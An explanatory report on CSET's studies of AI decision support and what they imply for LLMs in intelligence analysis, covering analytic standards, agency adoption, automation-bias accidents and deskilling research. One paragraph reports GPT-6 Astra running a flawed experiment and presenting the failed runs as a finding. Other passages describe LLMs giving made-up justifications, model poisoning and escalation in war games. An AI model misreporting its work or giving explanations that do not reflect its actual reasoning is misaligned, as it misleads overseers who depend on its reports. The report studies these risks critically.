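# CSET's studies of AI and large language models in intelligence and national security analysis

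## CSET and the use of AI in intelligence analysis

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies, among other topics, how the US military and government use artificial intelligence. Since 2024 its researchers have published several publications on software that helps commanders interpret incoming information and decide what to do. Intelligence agencies have a similar problem, and in 2026 they are quickly adopting similar technology. CSET has written mostly about the military and very little about intelligence agencies, but its findings on speed, reliability and staffing are relevant to intelligence analysis too.

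CSET opened in 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier run the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm. According to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its staff regularly advise military leaders, brief congressional staff, national security agencies and allied governments, and testify before Congress.

The annual report also lists donors by size of gift. In 2025 Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, gave between $100,000 and $999,999, as did the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations. Apple and two defense contractors, Forterra and Leidos, gave smaller sums, and the chipmaker NVIDIA gave less than $15,000. Several of these donors sell AI, or the hardware it runs on, and would gain from faster government adoption. CSET describes its approach as independent of government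 and funders, and the list does not tie any gift to the research on military decisions. Still, readers have reason to remember the donors' interests when a CSET author recommends that the Pentagon extend its software to more tasks.

### From raw reports to a judgment

In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name William Martin writes that decision-makers delegate both their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so the service recruits someone who can. It also photographs missile sites and intercepts messages. The sense-making is called all-source analysis, in which analysts judge what intelligence means by combining every kind of source, including human reports, intercepts, imagery and public material.

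Take an invented case. A policymaker wants to know whether a country is about to attack its neighbor, and the analyst has four reports:

- A satellite photo shows that a missile brigade has left its garrison.
- In an intercepted call, an officer grumbles about the food on "the exercise."
- A human source says the general staff has ordered an attack, but the source heard this from a colleague.
- A provincial newspaper announces road closures of the sort the army requests every autumn.

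The photo is good evidence that the brigade has moved, but it doesn't show why. The phone call suggests an exercise, though an officer who believed a cover story would talk the same way. The newspaper notice also suggests an exercise, but a deceptive government could easily plant one. Only the human source directly mentions an attack, and that source's information is secondhand. The judgment might read: "The brigade is probably deploying for its annual exercise. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, because one source of uncertain access contradicts it and we have no reporting from inside the general staff."

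Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets analytic standards for the intelligence community (IC), the US government agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), that collect and analyze intelligence. The standards are based on a law that, according to the Belfer Center (2024) at Harvard, called for a person or office responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, politically independent, drawn from all available sources and sound in its tradecraft, meaning its working methods. Directive 203 turned those aims into five analytic standards and spelled out the last in nine tradecraft standards.

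Several of the nine standards are especially important when analysts use AI. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. They must also say when and why a judgment has changed. Under the directive's 2015 text, "probably" means a likelihood of roughly 55 to 80 percent, while confidence describes how solid the evidence and reasoning are. The directive bars analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so the judgment above uses two sentences.

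### Where a language model could enter

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a request. Most of what the analyst in the example works with is text, so an LLM could help at almost any point, but the damage from a mistake depends on where it happens.

Search comes first, because someone has to find the four reports among thousands. *The Analytic Edge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes software that would learn an analyst's habits and recommend reporting the way a shopping site recommends products. If an analyst valued an intercept on some adversary, the software would suggest a related human-source report. If the software misses the secondhand warning, the analyst never learns that the warning exists. Translation has a similar weakness, since an analyst who cannot read the provincial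 newspaper cannot easily catch a bad translation of it.

Summary is the use that most tempts all-source analysts. An Air Force intelligence office, in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, argues that a tool able to summarize everything the IC knows about a topic is too powerful to ignore. The office has in mind retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first fetches relevant documents and the LLM then writes from them. But it also lists the trouble. LLMs hallucinate, meaning that they present false statements as fact. The same input can yield different outputs, and the model may make up its sources entirely. Nobody, the office remarks, would trust a human analyst who behaved that way. (The document poses a research question for others to take up, so it contains no measured error rates.)

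A made-up source plainly breaks the sourcing standard, but subtler errors may be harder to catch. For example, a summary might change "the source heard from a colleague that" to "the source reports that." The nouns are still correct, but the change makes the evidence for an attack look stronger than it is.

An LLM could also draft the judgment itself. AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, according to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita examined the closely related problem of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, in their CSET paper *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024).

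The analyst could instead write the judgment and ask the LLM to argue against it, for example by making the best case that the exercise is cover for an invasion. This seems the least disruptive use, because the human remains the author and Directive 203 already asks for alternatives. However, generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, as *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* also points out, and somebody has to take the time to refute them.

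### How military decision support compares

CSET's own work concerns AI-enabled decision support systems (AI-DSS), software that uses AI to gather and interpret data and offer information or options to a human decision-maker. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines these systems by six functions. An AI-DSS takes in and organizes all kinds of data, generates information suited to each user, and lets users build their own displays and reports. It also automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares its store of knowledge with others, and connects directly to existing systems. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the military first used to speed up targeting. An AI-DSS may contain an LLM, but it usually has many other components.

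Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe uses of AI that overlap with intelligence analysis. The inputs they list include intelligence reports, along with sensor data, logistics records and social media feeds. One of their sample outputs, for a commander of US forces across a whole region, flags unusual behavior by an adversary and assesses the risk, which is work that all-source analysts already do.

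Secrecy makes LLMs somewhat harder to use in intelligence analysis than in military systems, which also handle classified data. Defense One (2024) reported that analysts could not open commercial tools such as ChatGPT inside the secure rooms where they do their most sensitive work. That restriction has since eased somewhat, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that by April 2025 the CIA had generative AI on its top secret systems. But an agency also has to protect the identity of a human source from most of its own staff, and an LLM that can search every file could reveal that identity in an answer.

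Deception is a problem for both military commanders and intelligence analysts. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025), by Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues, lists it among the things that can skew a commander's data. An all-source analyst has to assume that a hostile service may have spent years shaping what a trusted source believes. AI adds another means of deception, and Fortune (2024) reported White House concern that adversaries could infiltrate and poison the models that US agencies adopt.

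The widest gap may lie in checking the answer afterward. A supply officer who uses an AI-DSS to plan an ammunition delivery finds out soon enough whether the shells arrived. The analyst in the example may never find out why the brigade moved. If no attack comes, perhaps it was an exercise all along, or perhaps the general staff changed its mind, possibly because somebody acted on the warning. Without a dependable record of right answers it is hard to score a human analyst, and just as hard to score an LLM. (Commanders share this difficulty when they ask what the enemy will do next, so the contrast is strongest for logistics and weakest for judgments about intentions.)

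The customers also differ, since an intelligence judgment has to come with reasons that a skeptical reader can question. The Indiana Lawyer's *Takeaways*, a reprint of a May 2024 Associated Press story, quotes Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director of analysis, who doubted that any president would accept a judgment just because a "black box" had produced it.

### Adoption at the CIA and the NSA

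By 2026, the CIA's Osiris platform already used LLMs to summarize public material and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. Public material is relatively easy to work with because it is plentiful and unclassified.

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Accounts differ on how much the AI did alone. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls the report "fully autonomous." But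 *AI+Intelligence Summit*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington group focused on technological competition that hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted." Neither Defense One nor Semafor gives the report's subject or says whether anyone checked it before it went to readers. The report is a milestone in production, but so far it provides very little evidence about the quality of AI-generated intelligence.

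Ellis also said that AI "co-workers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms, within two years, according to Semafor. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against tradecraft standards and flag trends for human review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a key judgment is the conclusion of the analysis, and an analyst who starts from an AI draft starts with a conclusion the AI has already produced. Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

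CIA director John Ratcliffe (2026) said in June that the agency "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*). He promised that it would take "smart risks" and make corrections along the way, with people still deciding what course to take. The CIA used to take up to 24 months to buy a major piece of technology, plus at least nine more for a security assessment, by which time an LLM would be obsolete. It now aims to finish most acquisitions within six months, though Ratcliffe did not say whether that includes the security assessment.

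The NSA intercepts more foreign communications than people could read. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes analysts days or weeks. The agency also wants access to every AI model and has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing them, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (Hoge, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState, relays a report that the NSA will reorganize around China and AI by January 2027.

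Intelligence professionals disagree about how quickly to adopt AI. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, William Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, fears that the IC could become obsolete before it notices, and calls for new investment and policy. Brigadier General David Elsen, an intelligence officer at the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, argued at the SCSP summit that failing to adopt AI carries more risk than adopting it. But Edmondson, a senior naval intelligence analyst, writes in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually erode deeper understanding, usually without causing immediate errors. Both fears could be justified, and an agency that measured only its output would miss the loss of understanding.

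### What CSET has published

A CSET job posting, *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, describes the center's research on national security uses of AI as covering military planning and operations, human judgment and control, commercial technology, and foreign militaries. It does not mention intelligence agencies. Other relevant work includes Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), on the Army corps that pioneered MSS, and CSET's *Coalition Operations*, on allied forces. Probasco also wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay on military judgment, which CSET lists as *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026).

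| Date | Study | Method | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | *Building the Tech Coalition* | Field study | MSS in the 18th Airborne Corps |
| November 2024 | *AI Safety and Automation Bias* | Historical cases | Overtrust in cars, aircraft and air defense |
| April 2025 | *AI for Military Decision-Making* | Conceptual analysis | Limits of AI-DSS, including LLMs |
| July 2026 | *Beyond Targeting* | Process case studies | Ammunition resupply and air tasking |
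| Summer 2026 | *Coalition Operations* | Review of use cases | AI-DSS among allies |
| August 2026 | *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* | Commentary | Human judgment in the military |

None of these studies tests an LLM on intelligence reporting, and CSET does not appear to have published a report on LLMs in the agencies' all-source work. The closest it comes is a sentence or two in *AI for Military Decision-Making*. Probasco, Toner and colleagues observe there that data about war is scarce, and that traditional intelligence methods, which draw on a richer understanding of context, can then be more valuable than an AI system's analysis. Readers who want CSET's advice for a CIA analyst have to infer it from studies of commanders and their staffs.

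## CSET's analysis of where language models fail

*AI for Military Decision-Making*, an April 2025 CSET brief by Probasco, Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner, gives the fullest account of these failures. It covers the operational level of war, between single engagements and national strategy, where commanders coordinate units, supplies and targets. The authors surveyed systems, mostly American, that companies and governments were advertising, requesting or already using, and read published research on how AI fails. They tested no software and admit that they didn't know exactly how the systems worked. The brief therefore describes kinds of failure to look for without estimating how often they happen.

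A few of the systems in the survey are close to intelligence work. For example, the intelligence agencies' research arm has a program called REASON to build software that challenges an analyst's argument and helps improve it.

The brief gives commanders three questions to ask about an AI-DSS:

- Does everyone understand what the system is for, and what it isn't for?
- Does the training data support the system's conclusions?
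- What can the person and the system do, and fail to do, when they work together?

### Using a system outside its scope

AI systems tend to fail when conditions differ meaningfully from their training data, a problem CSET calls context shift. In 2020, models that had been good at predicting shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might do badly in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. The people using a system don't always notice when it gets worse.

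None of these examples involves an LLM. An LLM's training data includes text about Houston, Russia and most other places, so it may perform better when the setting changes. But it is also harder to tell where that data ends, and therefore when to stop trusting the model.

Chatbots pose a related problem because they will attempt almost any task. CSET describes early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, analyze intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to a remote vehicle. CSET doesn't object in principle to LLMs in decision support, but it worries that people will use a conversational tool without clear limits for tasks that nobody has tested it on.

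CSET's most useful example is a tool that summarizes reports. A trained intelligence officer can use it responsibly because the officer has the background to notice a missed indicator or a hallucination. A senior commander may lack that background, so CSET argues that giving the commander the same tool would be irresponsible.

CSET does not apply this to intelligence agencies, but the same reasoning suggests that an agency could give a summarizer to the analyst who follows a country's missile brigades and should not let the summarizer write directly to a policymaker. Even so, an analyst who hasn't read the underlying reports can spot a summary that gets the country wrong, but probably not one that leaves out a new fact.

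There are questions that no system can answer with certainty. Someone who flips a fair coin thousands of times can become very sure that it lands heads half the time, but still can't predict the next flip. CSET's researchers call this irreducible uncertainty, and they think "What will my enemy do next?" has plenty of it. They contrast a ballistic missile, whose impact point follows from physical laws, with a social uprising. People have measured the weather for a long time and understand it fairly well, but they can reliably predict it only about a week ahead.

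In the invented case of the missile brigade, the general staff may not yet have decided whether to attack. More photographs of the brigade won't show whether it will attack, but a source inside the general staff could at least report that the staff was undecided.

### Predicting rare events

Commanders have trouble getting accurate data even about their own forces. One unit may have poor communications while another floods the system with readings from a single sensor. Enemies hide and deceive, and some are better at it than others. Social media offers plenty of data, but its users don't represent the whole population, and what they post may not match what they do.

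Scarce data is harder to fix. A company can collect an enormous number of posts, but there are at most hundreds of examples of the uprisings it wants to predict. This scarcity is why CSET prefers traditional intelligence analysis.

The authors give no figures, but some invented ones show the difficulty. Suppose that one country-week in 1,000 brings an uprising. A tool catches 95 percent of uprisings and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of quiet weeks. Over 100,000 country-weeks:

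- 100 weeks bring an uprising, and the tool catches 95 of them.
- 99,900 weeks are quiet, and the tool raises 4,995 false alarms.

Only 95 of the tool's 5,090 alarms are right, about 2 percent. Catching every uprising would hardly change that figure. For half of its alarms to be right, the tool would have to raise false alarms in only about 0.1 percent of quiet weeks, down from 5 percent.

Such a tool could still be useful. An uprising is about 19 times as likely in a week with an alarm as in an average week, so an office could use the alarms to decide which countries to read about first. But someone who hears that the tool "catches 95 percent of uprisings" may mistakenly take an alarm to mean a 95 percent chance of one. The 95 percent figure is also uncertain with so few cases to test on. If testers set aside 20 past uprisings and the tool caught 19, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere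 from about 75 percent to nearly 100.

CSET argues for traditional analysis but cites no test comparing analysts with software. Human analysts face the same rare events, and they raise false alarms too. An LLM is also trained on histories and news reports about past uprisings, not just a table of them, which may give it some of the context that CSET credits to traditional analysis. CSET's advice therefore fits a purely statistical predictor better than it fits an LLM.

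### Hallucination and invented reasons

According to CSET, LLMs hallucinate and also make up justifications for their recommendations. These justifications tend to match what the user expects to hear and may have little to do with what produced the answer. People who read them become more likely to accept bad advice.

CSET bases its warning that an LLM's invented reasons could mislead a trained analyst on two papers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A), and their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people who saw an AI's explanation were more likely to take its advice, whether or not the advice was right. That experiment predates ChatGPT and used simpler systems. Neither paper tested CSET's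 warning directly, but it is a reasonable extrapolation from them.

If the warning is right, it matters a great deal for intelligence, where judgments need reasons. Suppose an LLM concludes that the brigade is on an exercise because the analyst's question happened to contain the word "exercise." It could still justify that conclusion with a tidy paragraph about the road closures and the grumbling officer. A reviewer who checked every source would find nothing wrong, because the sources would all be real.

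### The five recommendations

CSET makes five recommendations, all about people and organizations. The authors also support technical fixes but assume human safeguards will remain essential. The right-hand column below is an inference, because the brief covers only the military.

| Recommendation | What CSET asks of the military | What it would require of an intelligence agency (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
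| Set criteria for deployment | Commanders decide when, where and for what a unit may use the system, and can withdraw it | Managers list the permitted tasks, perhaps translation but not key judgments, and suspend a tool if they suspect deception |
| Train and qualify operators | Operators study and practice, and those involved in lethal decisions may sit exams | Analysts practice on old cases with planted errors before they use a tool on live reporting |
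| Certify continuously | Units log how the system performs and share the results with testers and data scientists | The agency keeps prompts, sources and drafts, and people regularly check a sample |
| Appoint a responsible AI officer | Someone in the unit advises users and passes on reports of problems | Each analytic office has such a person, with clearance to see the reporting involved |
| Document incidents | The military keeps a central, searchable record and publishes some of it | Agencies share a record of errors that doesn't expose their sources |

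The first recommendation has a naval precedent. The Close-in Weapons System, a last-ditch defense for ships, can fire on its own, but the Navy allows this only under strict conditions. CSET recommends similar rules for AI-DSS, partly because people are tempted to use easy-to-use software for everything.

The authors call the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, an early leader in qualifying and certifying AI users.

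Certification would probably be the hardest of the five for an all-source office. The office could check each sentence of a summary against the original report and have linguists grade a sample of translations, but it would have much less evidence for grading a judgment about why the brigade moved. A good record on summaries might then persuade managers to trust the tool with judgments, even though nobody had been able to grade them.

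CSET argues that publishing some incident reports could prevent harm elsewhere and build public trust. But a report explaining how an LLM misread an intercept might reveal that the agency had the intercept. Even inside the agency, a searchable record of incidents could conflict with the rules on who may see a particular source's reporting.

### How CSET's advice developed

CSET had already raised some of these concerns in its 2023 policy brief on AI and escalation. According to the brief, leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but AI systems can fail in unexpected ways, so relying on them adds a new source of uncertainty. A badly trained system could give leaders false information and lead them to escalate unintentionally. Leaders who discovered that an enemy had compromised one of their systems might also escalate on purpose, because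 they could no longer be sure which of their own capabilities would work.

The 2023 brief recommends giving AI narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intent. That would be a strict rule for all-source analysts, who spend much of their time interpreting intent. The 2025 paper is somewhat more permissive. It calls for extra scrutiny of any system that predicts human behavior and insists on human judgment, but it doesn't rule out using AI for questions of intent.

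CSET published *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, an explainer on testing, in 2024. Many of the tests it describes are now dated, but its reasons for distrusting scores are still useful. Developers train models to do well on popular tests, test questions can leak into the training data, and changing the instructions can change the score. Above all, researchers had no solid way to tell how well a test score predicted performance on real work.

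### What newer models get wrong

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results in October against the standards Epoch applies to employees. The two leading models met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment.

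OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about what those models could do. An intelligence analyst makes the same kind of error when they take silence from a broken sensor as evidence that the enemy is quiet.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high rank on a general index did not guarantee work good enough for an employer, which fits the doubts about test scores in the 2024 explainer.

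Hallucination seems to have become a smaller part of the problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who used the model before its release, writes that its gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations." This is one experienced user's impression, but it is consistent with an earlier test described in One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. Experts graded work by AI and by people without knowing which was which, and the AI narrowly lost, mainly because it formatted results badly or didn't follow instructions exactly.

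Neither source gives a hallucination rate, and neither involves intelligence reporting or an adversary trying to deceive the reader. Still, CSET's warning about false statements has probably become outdated faster than its warnings about judgment. This only partly helps an agency, because a reviewer can check a false statement against its source much more easily than they can detect a poor sense of what matters.

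### Objections from both sides

Some intelligence specialists think too much caution prepares agencies for the wrong technology. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report by SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), makes this case and came out seven months before CSET's brief. SCSP and ASPI concede that the agencies' concerns were well founded at the time. But they argue that narrow uses, such as summarizing documents, will lag far behind what future systems can do, and that managers should plan for the AI of three to five years ahead. They also note that analysts who gather and weigh evidence by hand may miss something important. An LLM that sometimes misses a report may therefore still be better than a tired analyst with a thousand to read.

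Recent progress partly supports SCSP and ASPI. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their October test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Rules written around the failings of 2024 models would already be out of date. But a better model can't supply data on uprisings that never happened or report a decision the enemy hasn't made. CSET's points about scarce data and irreducible uncertainty should therefore remain valid longer than its points about hallucination.

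Other critics of current policy want firmer rules than CSET proposes. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, doesn't cover decision support systems. Officials have assumed that these systems leave the decision to a person. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that a system that ranks the options has shaped the decision before the person sees them. CSET would leave much to individual commanders, but they would amend the directive to make one named person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped choose the target.

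The proposed rules would also require systems to keep readable records of their reasoning. These records are useful only if they reflect how the system reached its answer. The memo asks for "faithful" ones, but Turpin's experiment gives some reason to doubt that the records would be faithful. A revised directive would also do little for all-source analysis, because the CIA is outside the Defense Department and the proposed rules concern the use of force.

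The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) argues that some claims about the risks of military AI are "overblown." It criticizes studies in which LLMs played countries in war games and escalated unpredictably, sometimes to nuclear weapons, but it doesn't mention CSET. It also criticizes vendors who market LLMs as ready to replace intelligence analysts, for much the same reasons as CSET.

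The article's main evidence is a counter-study that its authors describe as their own, apparently by two researchers at the Council. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had one small LLM play eight countries through a 14-day crisis, with 27 possible actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. They scored each action for how escalatory it was. The average score was 6.37 with the original instructions, and it fell 57 percent, to 2.76, when they also told the model to think through ways to de-escalate before acting. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They ran each version only ten times, and some escalation remained in every version.

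In Elbaum and Panter's experiment, adding an instruction of under 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 cut the model's escalation by more than half. This should reassure a military planner, who may well want less aggressive choices, more than an intelligence analyst, who needs to know whether an answer is correct. The experiment measured only how aggressive the model's choices were. If so few words can have this effect, the wording of an analyst's question might also change how threatening an adversary appears.

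## Historical cases of people trusting automated systems too much

CSET's April 2025 recommendations assume that trained people will catch many of a system's mistakes. Five months earlier, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) had examined accidents in which people failed to do so. None of the accidents involved an LLM, and some of the systems were not AI. But most of the people in them had to notice when the machine was wrong, which is roughly the job of an analyst who checks an AI draft.

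Automation bias usually leads to either an error of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, or an error of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because it trusted a faulty accounting system that made hundreds of them appear to be stealing.

Kahn and colleagues trace the bias to the user, the technical design and the organization, and give a case for each.

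### Drivers and pilots

In 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died when the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. Even Tesla's president at the time, Jon McNeill, had become inattentive while testing Autopilot in the weeks before the crash. He admitted in an email that he had missed exits because of emails and calls.

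The US road safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 Tesla crashes. Foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal ones. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts. The update included a written summary that drivers could skip, but no training. In April 2024, the regulator began investigating whether the fix worked.

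Kahn and colleagues blame the gap between what drivers think the software can do and what it can do. They recommend qualification standards for users and clearer communication from vendors. They also cite a study in which drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to less capable ones. An analyst who uses the newest commercial model at home and an older one on a classified network could make the same mistake.

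Airline pilots have far more training than drivers, so the aviation case is about how the automation is designed. Airbus aircraft have limits that the pilot cannot exceed, while Boeing aircraft warn the pilot but allow an override. Both approaches have good safety records when the manufacturer applies them consistently. Boeing departed from its approach with the 737 Max by adding software called MCAS to help prevent stalls and telling pilots too little about it. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The pilots had not reacted to the software as Boeing's safety assessment assumed they would.

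The Airbus example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice disrupted the speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the plane amid so many alerts that it was very hard to tell what was happening. Some critics also thought Airbus's protective automation had left pilots out of practice.

The recommendation here is to keep a design philosophy consistent and to explain any departure from it to existing users. That seems right, but neither example is a clear case of excessive trust. Boeing had not properly explained the 737 Max's software to its crews, and the Air France crew got into trouble after the automation had switched itself off. The two cases are better evidence that training can't make up for a confusing design. If a vendor replaced the model behind an intelligence agency's familiar tool without saying much about it, analysts who had learned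 where the old model failed would check the wrong places.

### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are similar air defense systems. Each tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, helps decide whether they are hostile, and guides missiles to hit them. Operators can identify every radar track by hand, or they can let the system pick out the threats and then themselves give the order to fire. In the most automated mode, the system fires on its own unless somebody stops it.

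The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, since an incoming ballistic missile leaves operators very little time to decide. Critics said Patriot training emphasized rote drills over judgment. The system had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave its crews another reason to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile defense system was involved in three friendly fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It faulted the displays, software, protocols and the Army's operating philosophy for the system.

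Removing the automatic mode would not have solved the problem. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a track that the system had misidentified.

The Navy gave people a larger role in its Aegis system. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft may be faulty and tells crews to ask other units to look. But it also says that crews must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and the right signal doesn't come back.

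In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation.

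CSET's researchers conclude that an organization's rules and training can bias people toward or against trusting automation, and that disasters can happen either way. They recommend that organizations base their policies on what a system can do and on their own priorities, and review those policies as the technology changes.

This is the most informative of the three cases because the machines were so similar, but it doesn't establish whose rules were safer. The three Patriot incidents and one Aegis incident can't be used to compare error rates, since nobody counted how often each system and its crew got it right. The incidents also took place 15 years apart in different wars. Kahn and colleagues picked cases that ended badly, which leaves out operators who correctly overruled a machine. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what that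 crew had learned.

It is also unclear how far the lesson applies to LLMs. A Patriot operator had seconds to accept or reject a label, while an analyst usually has hours and can read the sources. But an LLM can also give a persuasive argument for its answer, which a radar label doesn't include. An agency still has to choose something like a mode. If the AI drafts a key judgment and an analyst approves it, as might happen with the CIA's planned "co-workers", the arrangement resembles Patriot's semiautomatic setting. Having an analyst write the judgment and then ask the AI to argue against it is closer to the Navy's approach.

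### Losing skills to AI help

Probasco returned to the subject in the August 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which, according to CSET, examines how the military's growing use of AI could affect human judgment as the Pentagon brings more capable systems into operations and training. In March 2026, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* had warned that the Pentagon's LLM-based tools could make human judgment worse. Just Security raises the same concern about intelligence analysts, because critical thinking and research are among the skills people most often hand over to generative AI.

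If that is right, an analyst could get worse at checking the tool's output simply by using it every day. The evidence is mainly about doctors, programmers and people solving puzzles.

The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues, followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland and is reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). Four clinics introduced software that spots precancerous growths during colonoscopies, and doctors used it for some examinations but not others. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it.

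The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed somewhat. Venet Osmani points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may just have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

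A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved while using AI, but after they stopped, their results were not significantly different from when they started.

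Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. That would not reassure an intelligence agency much, because its analysts would be like the Polish doctors, using AI on most days and needing their own judgment when it fails.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how people learn a new skill, rather than how they keep an old one. They gave 52 software engineers two tasks with a programming library they had never used, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others. People checking an AI's work have to find errors, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors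 in code, according to Anthropic, where the research was done.

The results depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Engineers who handed over the whole task averaged 39 percent, while those who had the AI write code and then worked to understand it averaged 86. (These figures come from dividing 26 people into six groups that they had in effect chosen for themselves, so they are only suggestive.)

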